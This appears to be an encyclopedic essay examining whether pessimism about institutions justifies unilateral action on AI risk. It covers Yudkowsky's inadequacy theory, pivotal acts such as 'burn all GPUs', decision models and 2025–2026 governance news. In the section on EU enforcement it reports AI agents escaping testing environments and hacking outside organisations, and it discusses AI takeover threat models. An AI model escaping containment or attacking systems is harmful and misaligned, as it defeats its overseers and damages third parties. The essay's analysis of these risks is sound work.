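# Civilizational inadequacy as a justification for unilateral action on AI risk

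## What is the argument for acting alone on AI risk?

Civilizational inadequacy is the claim that a society reliably fails to solve certain problems even when people know the solution and could afford it. Some people who expect advanced artificial intelligence to be catastrophic draw a practical conclusion from that claim. If governments and companies are going to respond too late, they reason, then somebody has to take unilateral action, meaning a step by one person, group or state that affects everyone and to which the others have not agreed. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

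1. AI may soon kill or disempower everyone.
2. Governments, companies and other institutions will not prevent this in time.
3. A small group could prevent it.
4. The group's attempt would not make matters worse than waiting.
5. Nothing else, such as the rights of the people affected, forbids the attempt.

So the group should act.

The first premise concerns AI far more capable than an ordinary chatbot. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means a system with a wide range of human-level cognitive abilities. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task, and alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that companies train AI systems without understanding what goals the training produces, and that a superintelligence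 with the wrong goals would defeat humanity. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on these dangers, and Soares is its president. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and objected that it leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in a takeover, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. These objections do little to weaken the premise, which is only that AI *may* kill or disempower everyone, and Kraus grants that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. They matter more for the later premises, because a remedy that seems sensible when doom is nearly certain can seem reckless when the risk is 5%.

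People have had four kinds of action in mind. A pivotal act is a single action, usually imagined as using powerful AI, that decisively improves humanity's chances, for example by stopping all dangerous AI projects. Building first means that people who fear the technology develop it themselves, hoping that the leading developer will be careful. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* outlines one plan of this general type, which assumes a "responsible AI company" in the lead, whose leaders would slow down for several months to reduce the risk. Secret development hides the work from rivals, governments or the public. Drastic advocacy is protest or pressure beyond ordinary lobbying and persuasion, from hunger strikes and blockades to sabotage and violence.

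The premises need different kinds of evidence. The record of institutions is the evidence for judging whether they are so unlikely to act in time that acting alone is the better option. Whether a small group could succeed depends on what a pivotal act would involve, whether building AI first helps, and whether secrecy makes development safer. The claim that an attempt would do no harm faces doubts about how such plans affect everyone else's behaviour, whether the group has misjudged the situation, and what would happen to the power it gained. The last premise is moral, and depends on who has the right to decide for everyone and whether the same reasoning would also excuse sabotage or violence.

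The argument for acting alone depends mostly on pessimism about institutions. The less likely a group thinks humanity is to survive if it waits, the lower the chance of success that seems to justify acting. Let *w* be the chance that humanity survives if the group waits, and *s* the chance that its attempt succeeds. Suppose that success guarantees survival and failure halves *w*. Acting then gives a survival chance of *s* + (1 − *s*)*w*/2, which beats waiting when *s* is greater than *w*/(2 − *w*). A group that puts *w* at 60% needs a chance of success above 43%, while one that puts it at 10% needs only a little over 5%. But the calculation ignores rights, and the group that wants to act supplies both numbers.

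### Where the idea of inadequacy comes from

The vocabulary for the second premise comes from Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), which is mostly about economics, medicine and self-confidence. In the opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Yudkowsky asks when a person should expect to do better than the experts and institutions already working on a problem. He argues against what he calls modest epistemology, the habit of deferring to them on the assumption that anyone who disagrees is probably fooling himself. Among his first examples is AI before 2015, when he recalls that plenty of effort went into making AI more capable and almost none into alignment. He asks whether he should have inferred from this neglect that there was no productive work to do.

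His answer rests on a distinction between three properties. A market is efficient, relative to a particular person, when that person cannot predict the average direction in which a price will move. Inexploitability is a weaker property, which requires only that people who see an error in the price cannot profit from it. House prices in a boom town may be plainly too high, but nobody can short-sell a house, so the people who see the error cannot profit from it and their knowledge does not correct the price. Adequacy concerns results that people want, whether or not anyone can profit from them. Part of a society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if somebody has already taken the obvious opportunities to do so, and inadequate if such opportunities remain. A system can be both inadequate and inexploitable, in which case it wastes lives and an outsider who tries to fix it gains neither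 money nor standing.

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy into three groups. Sometimes the people who make a decision gain little from making it well. Sometimes they cannot get reliable information that somebody else has. Sometimes the system is in a bad equilibrium, where each person does best by keeping to an arrangement as long as the others do, even though all of them would be better off leaving it together.

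His main example has all three. Some newborns cannot digest food and need intravenous feeding. American hospitals used a formula whose fat came from soybean oil, and many of the infants developed liver disease. In one trial the book cites, 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 switched to fish oil. A researcher who ran a large confirming study would have earned little credit, since journals and universities reward the original discovery. Parents and voters could not tell this warning from the many others they heard. A doctor who gave the unapproved formula without permission would have lost their job.

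Texas Medical Center's *New drug helps reverse liver damage in preemies* (2018) reported that Texas Children's Hospital had treated nearly 300 babies with the fish-oil product, Omegaven, over the previous decade, but the book, relying on a 2012 source, describes only one hospital, in Boston, as able to provide it. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the product on July 27, 2018, about eight months after the book came out. The FDA (2018) noted that the studies, which compared treated babies with the records of earlier patients, could not show that fish oil was better than soybean oil, and that it had not been shown to prevent the disease. So the regulator was slow, but the evidence was also weaker than the book's talk of poisoned babies suggests. The slowness matters most for the argument about AI, because a regulator that takes ten years to correct a mistake still helps babies born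 later, but nobody would be left to benefit from correcting a mistake that killed everyone.

The book's other leading example has fared worse. Yudkowsky sided with a handful of economics bloggers who held that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars. He argued that such an error could last because the bank's governors earned no bonus for growth and nobody else could change the policy. He wrote that real output had been falling, but grew by 2.3% after the bank reversed course in 2013. In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Barnett (2023) checked the official figures and found that output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the slump of the Great Recession, and that the trend did not visibly change afterwards. Barnett does not defend the bank's old policy, but Yudkowsky had offered the case as one where events confirmed an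 outsider's judgement, and they did not clearly do so. The theory of how institutions fail is still plausible, but the evidence that outsiders can tell which ones are failing is much weaker.

### From trusting one's own judgement to acting for everyone

Even if the theory is right, it supports far less than the argument requires. The book's preface, quoted in MIRI's *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”*, describes a way to guess where society will or won't be effective at reaching widely shared goals. In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson asked a more practical question, which was when a person may *act* as if they know better than the leading experts. Yudkowsky mostly recommends small, private acts. For example, his wife had a severe winter depression that standard light therapy did not cure. He searched for studies of much brighter light, found none, and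 hung about 130 LED bulbs around their apartment, which seems mostly to have worked. If it had failed, the couple would have lost some hundreds of dollars.

As an alternative to modesty, Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *Living in an Inadequate World* for deciding case by case whether to trust oneself over "a particular facet of your civilization", and for checking the results whenever possible. He says most people should expect no more than two occasions in a lifetime when years of work would let them substantially improve on what their civilization knows. Perhaps once a year, they might put together a better solution from other people's ideas, for their own use only.

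Acting on everyone's behalf lacks the features that made trying the light bulbs safe. Most of the people a mistake would harm had no part in choosing the experiment. The group also cannot count on being able to adjust after seeing the result, because an act large enough to stop all dangerous AI projects may allow only one attempt.

The same theory counts against the premise that a small group could succeed. In Yudkowsky's account, one altruist in the right place can often fix a system with a single fault, but someone working alone usually cannot fix a system with two. He concludes that individuals who are not billionaires generally cannot fix a grossly inadequate system. His closing chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* (2017), says that "it's much easier to save yourself than your country". Anyone who believes both that institutions are hopeless and that a few people can rescue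 the world must therefore explain how those few can overcome the obstacles that stop everyone else. The usual answer is powerful AI, which might let a small group get results without the cooperation of researchers, regulators or voters.

A reader commenting on that closing chapter found another gap. Inadequacy analysis estimates how likely society is to neglect an idea, given that the idea is good. Someone deciding whether to act needs to know how likely an idea is to be good, given that society has neglected it. These probabilities can differ widely. Suppose that one promising idea in ten is good, and that society neglects half of the good ones and 95% of the bad ones. A neglected idea then has less than a 6% chance of being good. By the same reasoning, a government's failure to take up a drastic plan for AI is not a reason to think the plan is good, however badly governments work.

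Yudkowsky predicted that someone would "horribly misuse" the book's advice. He also argued that the world is not doomed to its present level of inadequacy, because people can redesign some incentives and work around others. A reader could accept every chapter and still conclude that the right response to AI risk is to reform the institutions.

### Two kinds of pessimism

In an April 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". Kraus quotes the line as the start of a long period of public pessimism. The line combines two judgements that a person can hold separately. The technical problem may be too hard for anyone to solve in the time available, and institutions may not make the effort or may not use a solution if they have one.

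Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book relies on the technical judgement that aligning a superintelligence is beyond humanity's current knowledge and skill. They propose an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. They doubt that humanity responds well to shocks, but their call for a treaty suggests they don't think institutions are beyond hope. *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, makes the institutional case instead. It argues that even if alignment were completely solved, the advantage of moving first could push developers to deploy advanced AI without using the solution properly, and any company that slowed down for safety would risk losing ground to less careful rivals.

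*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) illustrates how much institutions might matter. AI safety researcher Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in a world with strong political will to prevent one, and at 75% in a world with almost no dedicated effort. These are one person's estimates, but the technical problem is the same in both worlds, so nearly all of the difference comes from how much time and effort people give to it. Greenblatt recommended concentrating on the cases in between, where the staff and leaders of AI companies have the most influence, and did not conclude that outsiders should act alone.

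Which kind of action could make sense depends on how pessimistic someone is about alignment and about the institutions handling it. Someone with little hope of solving alignment but some faith in governments has reason to campaign for a treaty, while someone who thinks alignment is manageable but distrusts other developers has reason to build first. A group that plans a pivotal act with AI has to hold a narrower view, that alignment is too hard for ordinary developers but easy enough for the group to get one very powerful system to carry out one enormous task safely.

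## Are institutions so unlikely to act in time that acting alone is the better bet?

A group with little faith in governments can justify acting alone only if it also believes that humanity's chances are better with its attempt than without it. Relying on institutions that will probably fail may still be the better bet if the group's attempt would probably fail too and would also do damage.

### The comparison

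The earlier calculation assumed that a failed attempt halves humanity's chance of survival. A more general version lets the damage vary. Let *q* be the chance that institutions prevent a catastrophe if nobody acts alone, and *r* the chance that they prevent it once somebody tries. An attempt can push *r* below *q* by provoking rivals, by discrediting the people who want reform, or by causing the disaster itself. Let *s* be the chance that the attempt succeeds where institutions fail. If the group acts, humanity survives when institutions succeed anyway, which has probability *r*, or when they fail and the group succeeds, which has probability (1 − *r*)*s*. Acting alone is better only if

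*r* + (1 − *r*)*s* > *q*, which is the same as *s* > (*q* − *r*)/(1 − *r*).

The numbers in this table are illustrations and nobody's estimates.

| *q* (nobody acts alone) | *r* (somebody tries) | *s* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | about 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | about 0.03 |

If the attempt does no harm to institutions, as in the second row, any chance of success above zero is enough. The attempt does ten percentage points of damage in both the first and third rows, but it needs nearly twice the chance of success where institutions were likely to cope, because it can help only when they fail.

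The threshold never exceeds *q*, because even an attempt that destroyed every chance of institutional success (*r* = 0) would only need *s* to be greater than *q*. For somebody who gives institutions a 5% chance, a success rate just above 5% is therefore enough, however much the attempt might damage institutions' chances. This makes the argument look easy to anyone deeply pessimistic about institutions.

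It is harder than it looks, for two reasons. Nobody can reliably tell a 3% chance of success from a 1% chance, and at these levels that difference determines whether acting is the better bet. The formula also compares acting with doing nothing, but the group could put the same effort into helping institutions. If that raised *q* from 0.05 to 0.10 while *r* stayed at 0.02, the attempt would need a chance of success above 8%. Greenblatt's estimate of takeover risk is much lower in a world with strong political will, which suggests that helping institutions could achieve a lot.

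The model also leaves out rights, as the earlier calculation did. It includes only one group deciding whether to act, though several might reason the same way and interfere with each other. And it counts every outcome as either survival or ruin, so survival under a permanent dictatorship scores the same as survival with freedoms intact.

### Why agreement on AI is hard

There is a general case for a low *q* even if politicians are neither foolish nor corrupt. Dasdan (2026) gives a structural argument in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. Suppose that each company or state does better by pressing ahead with AI whatever the others do, but that all would be better off if everyone held back. Then pressing ahead is the only stable outcome of a single round, even if everyone understands the danger. Repeated dealings can sometimes sustain restraint, but only if the parties can detect and punish cheating,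 and Dasdan sees four obstacles to that. No world authority can enforce an agreement. Developers can hide training runs and copy software. It may be unclear which abilities are dangerous until somebody has built them. Once the others have stopped, each party has a strong reason to continue in secret.

Dasdan compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight points and finds it harder to control on most of them. Chemical weapons had limited military use and carried a taboo. Nuclear programmes need materials and plants that inspectors can look for. Leading in AI brings prestige, and armies and ordinary businesses use the same systems. Dasdan considers this shared use the most important barrier to control, since a state that restricted military AI would also have to give up much of the economic benefit.

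Treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons came years or decades after the weapons were first used. Large-scale use of chemical weapons began in 1915, a ban on their use followed in 1925, and the comprehensive treaty came only in 1993. Nuclear weapons were first used in 1945, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968. Governments had decades to learn from disasters that had already happened, which they could not do after human extinction.

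The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Dasdan quotes, adds that the actors best able to regulate AI least want to, and that those who most want regulation have little power to impose it. A country with no major AI company, for example, shares the risk of extinction but has few ways to make an American or Chinese developer stop.

These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but they do not put *q* near zero. The ratings are one author's judgement, and Dasdan does not claim to have shown that pressing ahead is best for every party, and cites work that disputes it. One formal model produces this kind of dilemma only for some parameter values. For others, it produces a game in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the others to show it too. If governments are in that second situation, they lack assurance that the others will hold back. Inspection could provide some, because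 the largest training runs depend on specialised chips and data centres that outsiders can partly observe. It also matters whether leaders believe the warnings, because a state that expects the winner to lose control of its own AI has much less reason to want to win.

### What governments have done

The record up to early 2025 gave pessimists plenty of support. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, recall that prominent industry figures called for a six-month pause in March 2023, but none followed. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI dealt mainly with issues such as fraud and cybersecurity, and the Trump administration revoked it. California's governor vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic harm in September 2024. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI that year, but it does not specifically address extinction.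 Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to act, because the right to life obliges them to take precautions against even an uncertain threat of this size. Such a duty does little to make timely action more likely unless a court or a rival government is willing to enforce it.

Since then the European Union has gone furthest in making binding law. Its AI Act requires developers to follow rules on transparency and reducing risk, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. That power soon faced its first serious test. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, escaped from testing environments at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached the model-hosting platform Hugging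 Face, and Anthropic's attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. As of December 6 it had not opened a formal investigation, though one could begin in December or January and end in a fine of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

A company would take a fine of that size seriously, but the Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. This is a serious gap for extinction risk, because a superintelligence could escape while still being tested, before there was any product for a regulator to inspect.

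The EU has also delayed its duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which an amendment moved to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). Pessimists can fairly cite this as proof that deadlines slip. The delay is less relevant to extinction risk, because those duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and education, and the Commission can already enforce the rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

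Diplomacy between the United States and China has produced meetings but little in writing. In statements from September 2026, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American statement calls this a Super Intelligence Dialogue, but "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. According to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), the two-day summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Neither government promised to stop or slow anything.

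Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same article noted that Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just beforehand. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The understanding was plainly limited even on the day of the meeting, which Euronews covered under the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A channel for incidents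 could still be worth having because it might stop an accident from turning into a war, but it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further in words on November 30, when he called for an urgent international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants people to be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, developers to report incidents quickly, and independent experts to check how developers manage the risks. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" along these lines, and Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

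On the same day, the government published a letter from its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. So a head of government has accepted much of the pessimists' diagnosis. The announcement calls for openness and responsibility from AI companies but places no legal duty on them, and the compact does not yet exist.

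In the United States, the strongest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill's terms would cover existing systems. Congress has not passed the bill.

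The prospects for a law of this kind improved in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis in Transformer, judged that AI decided few votes outside some local contests, but that pro-safety campaign groups did well and strong legislation had become much more likely. The new Congress takes over in January 2027. Any bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

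### Is there enough time?

This record is evidence against the claim that institutions will do nothing. A regulator with real powers has questioned two leading companies, the two main rivals have agreed to talk, and a G20 member has put the control of AI at the top of its agenda. Most of this happened within about four months. But almost none of it obliges anyone to stop building a dangerous system, and the pessimists' best argument is that institutions may act too late.

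The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predictions much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. The update's forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35% to 65%. If they are right, Britain's compact and any new American law would have to be drafted, agreed and enforced within months of each other, whereas the nuclear treaty took 23 years. Institutions have moved fast in emergencies, as with Covid-19 vaccines, but usually after the harm had begun.

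However, the forecast puts this in 2027 *barring a substantial deliberate slowdown*, which is what a successful institution would bring about. It estimates how long governments have if they do not intervene, so it cannot be evidence that they won't. A short deadline also counts against acting alone. A small group that needs years to build a safe and decisive technology of its own has the same few months, so *s* falls along with *q*.

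Someone who accepts the short forecasts could reasonably put *q* well below one half. Putting it as low as 5% also requires believing that governments already alarmed enough to hold summits on AI risk would stay passive as the evidence became much more frightening. The record does not rule that out, but it was easier to believe in early 2025 than it is now.

### How much damage would an attempt do?

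A low *q* does not show that acting alone is the better bet without an estimate of *r*, and the past failures of institutions are no guide to *r*. The best-developed discussion concerns a state that tries to reach superintelligence first and dominate the rest. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that states have gone to war before to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They doubt that China or the United States would attack a nuclear-armed opponent over an activity that looked harmless. If the opponent's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, however, either might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. That risk lowers *r*. Such an attempt would lower *r* further by encouraging secrecy and taking time away from safety research, which makes the original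 disaster more likely.

MIRI's own policy researchers reached a similar view from a much more pessimistic starting point. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, and they call today's light regulation extremely unsafe. They still do not recommend that anyone act alone. They compare four paths the world could take, including a project in which the US government races ahead and takes control of AI development everywhere. They rate that project as high risk for loss of control, war, and locking in a bad regime. They rate an internationally agreed halt as low risk on the first two and middling on the third. These ratings too are the judgements of two authors. They list the difficulty of achieving a halt as its first drawback.

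Barnett and Scher also list seven things that the American project would have to get right, including keeping its lead, avoiding war, keeping the AI under control and preventing a seizure of power at home. Suppose, for illustration, that the seven are independent. If each has an 80% chance of going well, the chance that all seven do is about 21%, which exceeds even the 11% threshold in the table. If each has a 50% chance, the figure is below 1%, which falls short of the 3% that a deep pessimist would need. Someone who thinks that alignment is close to impossible cannot put the chance of keeping the AI under control anywhere near 80%, and this directly lowers their estimate of *s*. This is probably why some people who expect the worst from AI still prefer a treaty that they consider unlikely.

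### Can pessimism make itself true?

The comparison so far has treated *q* as fixed, but it depends partly on how many capable people work for institutions, vote for reform and defend it in public. Suppose, for illustration, that institutions have a 30% chance if everyone who worries about AI supports them and a 5% chance if nobody does. Whichever figure is widely believed will become correct and look like good judgement, because people who expect 30% will see a point in helping and people who expect 5% will leave.

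No single group has much power to change this. A group that supplied a hundredth of the support would lower *q* by only a quarter of a percentage point by leaving, so it could correctly conclude that its help made almost no difference. But if a hundred such groups reasoned this way and left, *q* would fall from 30% to 5%.

Rendall and colleagues see the same danger between states. In their reading, China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, although many Americans say it is. But they think it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold. American officials who gave up on an agreement because they were sure China would never accept one could therefore push China into racing.

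The natural reply is that predicting failure can also prevent it. People who give warnings usually hope to be proved wrong, and there are signs that governments have been listening. The American and Chinese announcement of September 2026 followed weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation, and Burnham made his appeal on the same day that he released a warning from his own experts. Neither case proves that the warnings caused the response, and the open letter of 2023 shows that a famous warning can fail. Still, some pessimists have done so much to get institutions to pay attention that it would be odd to blame pessimists for undermining them.

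A group that doubts institutions will act in time can still try to make them more likely to do so. MIRI spent most of its history on technical research but turned towards policy and public communication from 2023, when its view of the technical problem was bleak. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the means of halting AI before there is the political will to use them, so that they could act quickly if that will emerged. A group that instead gives up on reform to prepare its own attempt takes some support away from institutions, so their later failure would not be independent evidence that it was right to leave.

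## What is a pivotal act, and why was one thought necessary?

A group that gives up on institutions needs another plan, and the best-known one is a pivotal act, usually carried out with a powerful AI. Yudkowsky introduced the term, and the idea behind it shaped MIRI's strategy for years.

### What counts as pivotal

Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act strictly, as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. He compares the future of AI to a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good outcomes and black for ruin, and someone keeps dealing until an ace turns up. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be well worth doing, but the change would be too small to count as pivotal.

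In one of Yudkowsky's examples, developers use an AI to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. They then run fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives each of them a century of thinking time in under four days. The researchers might still fail to work out how to align a superintelligence, but they would no longer be racing everyone else, so this would count as a pivotal act. Another example is an AI so tightly confined that people learn from it only whether a theorem they chose beforehand has a valid proof. That might help mathematicians a great deal, but it would not count as a pivotal act, because nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would save the world.

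He expects people to be tempted to stretch the term "pivotal act", and asks them not to. Someone applying for an AI safety grant may prefer to write a paper they know they can finish, such as one on self-driving lorries and unemployment. They could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. Every link might be real, but the paper would be one small influence among thousands, and the grant would have funded ordinary research labelled as pivotal.

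The word "pivotal" once also covered catastrophes of the same size. By late 2021 researchers had limited it to good events, because they had no short term for winning moves. The change made the term clearer but easier to misuse, since success is now part of the definition. A group can plan an act and hope it will prove pivotal, but anyone who describes the choice as one between a pivotal act and waiting assumes that the act would work.

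### The argument in "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky argued that humanity would need such an act in "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons for pessimism that he published in June 2022. He says the means to build dangerous AI are spreading, because graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. In his view, if the leaders all hold back, they only postpone the danger, because actors with less and less computing power will eventually gain the same ability. He allows one exception, a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software.

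A careful developer cannot prevent catastrophe by building only something weak and safe. He remarks that a sponge is very safe, but making one does not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. So while only a few actors have AGI, one of them must use it to do something large enough to stop the rest from doing so.

Yudkowsky thinks there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning that an AI too weak to be dangerous could not stop every other AI project. He reasons that if ordinary human ability were enough, people could do it today. They can't, because the people running those projects would resist and are about as capable as anyone trying to stop them. The job therefore takes an AI that can devise things humans could not, and its makers could not count on weakness to keep it safe. Nor could they give it only the harmless abilities, because skills carry over from one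 use to another, just as a system that has learned to drive red cars can drive blue ones. They would be running something able to kill everyone and relying on its design to prevent that, much as the operators of a nuclear reactor rely on its design to prevent a meltdown.

His usual example of a strong enough act is "burn all GPUs", using tiny self-replicating machines that an AI has designed. He offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required, not as a proposal. He says a group should not actually try it, because the machines would have to find every GPU in a complicated world, and making an AI do that safely would be needlessly hard. He also says that every pivotal act he knows of is too far outside acceptable politics to discuss openly, and that this example lets him tell outraged listeners he does not advocate it. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, pointed out in *Pivotal outcomes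 and pivotal processes* (2022) that people could still read the passage as a plan, and that a laboratory with such a plan would frighten everyone else.

The weakest step is the claim that people cannot stop the other projects without AI, which is mostly a political judgement rather than a technical one. Governments could in principle track the chips and close the data centres, which would achieve much of what burning the GPUs would. Barnett and Scher note that the most advanced training still needs many thousands of specialised chips, although they warn that this could change. Yudkowsky set such options aside because he expected governments to fail. When somebody suggested that governments might prepare ways to shut down runaway or reckless AI projects, he called the idea "obviously impossible in real life" and said its supporters should first try the much simpler task of banning gain-of-function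 research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Civilizational inadequacy is therefore a premise of the argument for a pivotal act, and anyone who rejects that premise need not accept the conclusion.

### Earlier versions

MIRI had reached a similar view some years earlier by working backwards from a good future. In the strategy section of a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) argued that humanity would need a long stable period to decide what it wanted, because people making irreversible choices in a hurry would probably choose terribly. Before that, somebody would have to end the acute risk period, when some actor could build AI that destroys humanity and nothing reliably prevents it. MIRI thought the most likely way to end it was for a project to build an aligned AGI with only the minimum necessary abilities and have it automate a small set of scientific and engineering tasks. The project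 would need trustworthy leaders, a commitment to the common good, strict secrecy, and a big enough lead to spend time on safety. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all these conditions.

Some readers took this for MIRI's own plan. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explained that MIRI was not trying to develop AGI and had only described what it would be least surprised to see if things went well. The appeal also left open who the builder would be, with possibilities ranging from a small startup to a large multinational collaboration. So a pivotal act does not have to be unilateral. If most of the world's governments agreed to run the project together, it would have far wider consent than any AI company has today.

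In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed whether something less drastic than a pivotal act would be enough. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a few actors had AGI, and that somebody would have to act within that period. Ngo suggested using AI to speed up alignment research instead. Yudkowsky replied that this would be even more dangerous than using an AI to engineer tiny machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail.

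Ngo thought that training could produce a system that was better than people at science but much less inclined to pursue goals in the world. For example, if it was trained only on tasks lasting hours or days, it might not stay on task when left running for a month. Yudkowsky did not rule out narrow systems of this kind, and agreed that limiting an AI's attention span could reduce the danger. But he could think of no pivotal act that such a system could perform. If a rock could save the world, he said, "I can build you a very safe rock". Had he known of a pivotal act that required only proving theorems, it would immediately have become his favourite line of research.

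Yudkowsky was not worried by the idea that AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before any catastrophe. He was commenting on *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo's write-up of his side of the debate. He reasoned that a proof would not help anyone stop other AI projects, whereas the ability to design tiny machines might.

### Could it work if alignment is so hard?

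Even a sound argument that humanity needs a pivotal act would not show that one is possible. The group's AI has to be powerful enough to stop everyone else and aligned well enough not to kill them, and it has to be both on the first serious attempt. Yudkowsky said he would accept an AI that carried out the task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, reasoning that anyone who could get that far could probably get the risk below 5% with slightly more effort. He thought AI research was not on course to meet even this low standard.

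The people most pessimistic about alignment have the least reason to expect a pivotal act to succeed. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of reaching AGI before its rivals, and an aligned AI would have an 80% chance of stopping them. If the group puts its chance of aligning the AI at 50%, its overall chance of success is 20%. If it puts that chance at 5%, its overall chance is 2%.

Supporters can fairly reply that an AI needs less alignment to perform a single task than to run the world, which is why MIRI wanted a system with minimal abilities. How much less depends on the task. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that aligning an AI for the act he actually had in mind would be easier than aligning one to melt GPUs. He did not say what the act was, so outsiders cannot judge how much easier it would be.

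Checking the AI's plan before carrying it out might also make up for imperfect alignment. A reader commenting on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) doubted this would be practical. People might need months or years to understand a design for tiny machines well enough to be sure it would attack only GPUs, and not humans or the AI's own off-switch. If Yudkowsky is right that the group would have between three months and two years, the check could use up all of that time.

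Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that in almost every field it is much easier to verify a solution than to find one. He also called the notion of a pivotal act misguided. In his view, aligned AI systems could shorten the dangerous period in several ways at once, none of which has to be decisive. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate the risks convincingly, and take up opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. He expected AI to become useful for alignment research well before it became catastrophically dangerous, whereas Yudkowsky doubted there would be much time between the two.

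Supporters of pivotal acts can reasonably reply that a collection of helpful measures may never add up to safety. If ten laboratories could each still destroy the world, better research and a better-informed public may only delay the disaster. In Christiano's picture, helpful uses of AI must stay ahead of dangerous ones for as long as anyone can build dangerous AI. But many hazardous systems are safe because they have many partial protections. A nuclear plant, for example, relies on layers of equipment and procedure rather than on one decisive intervention.

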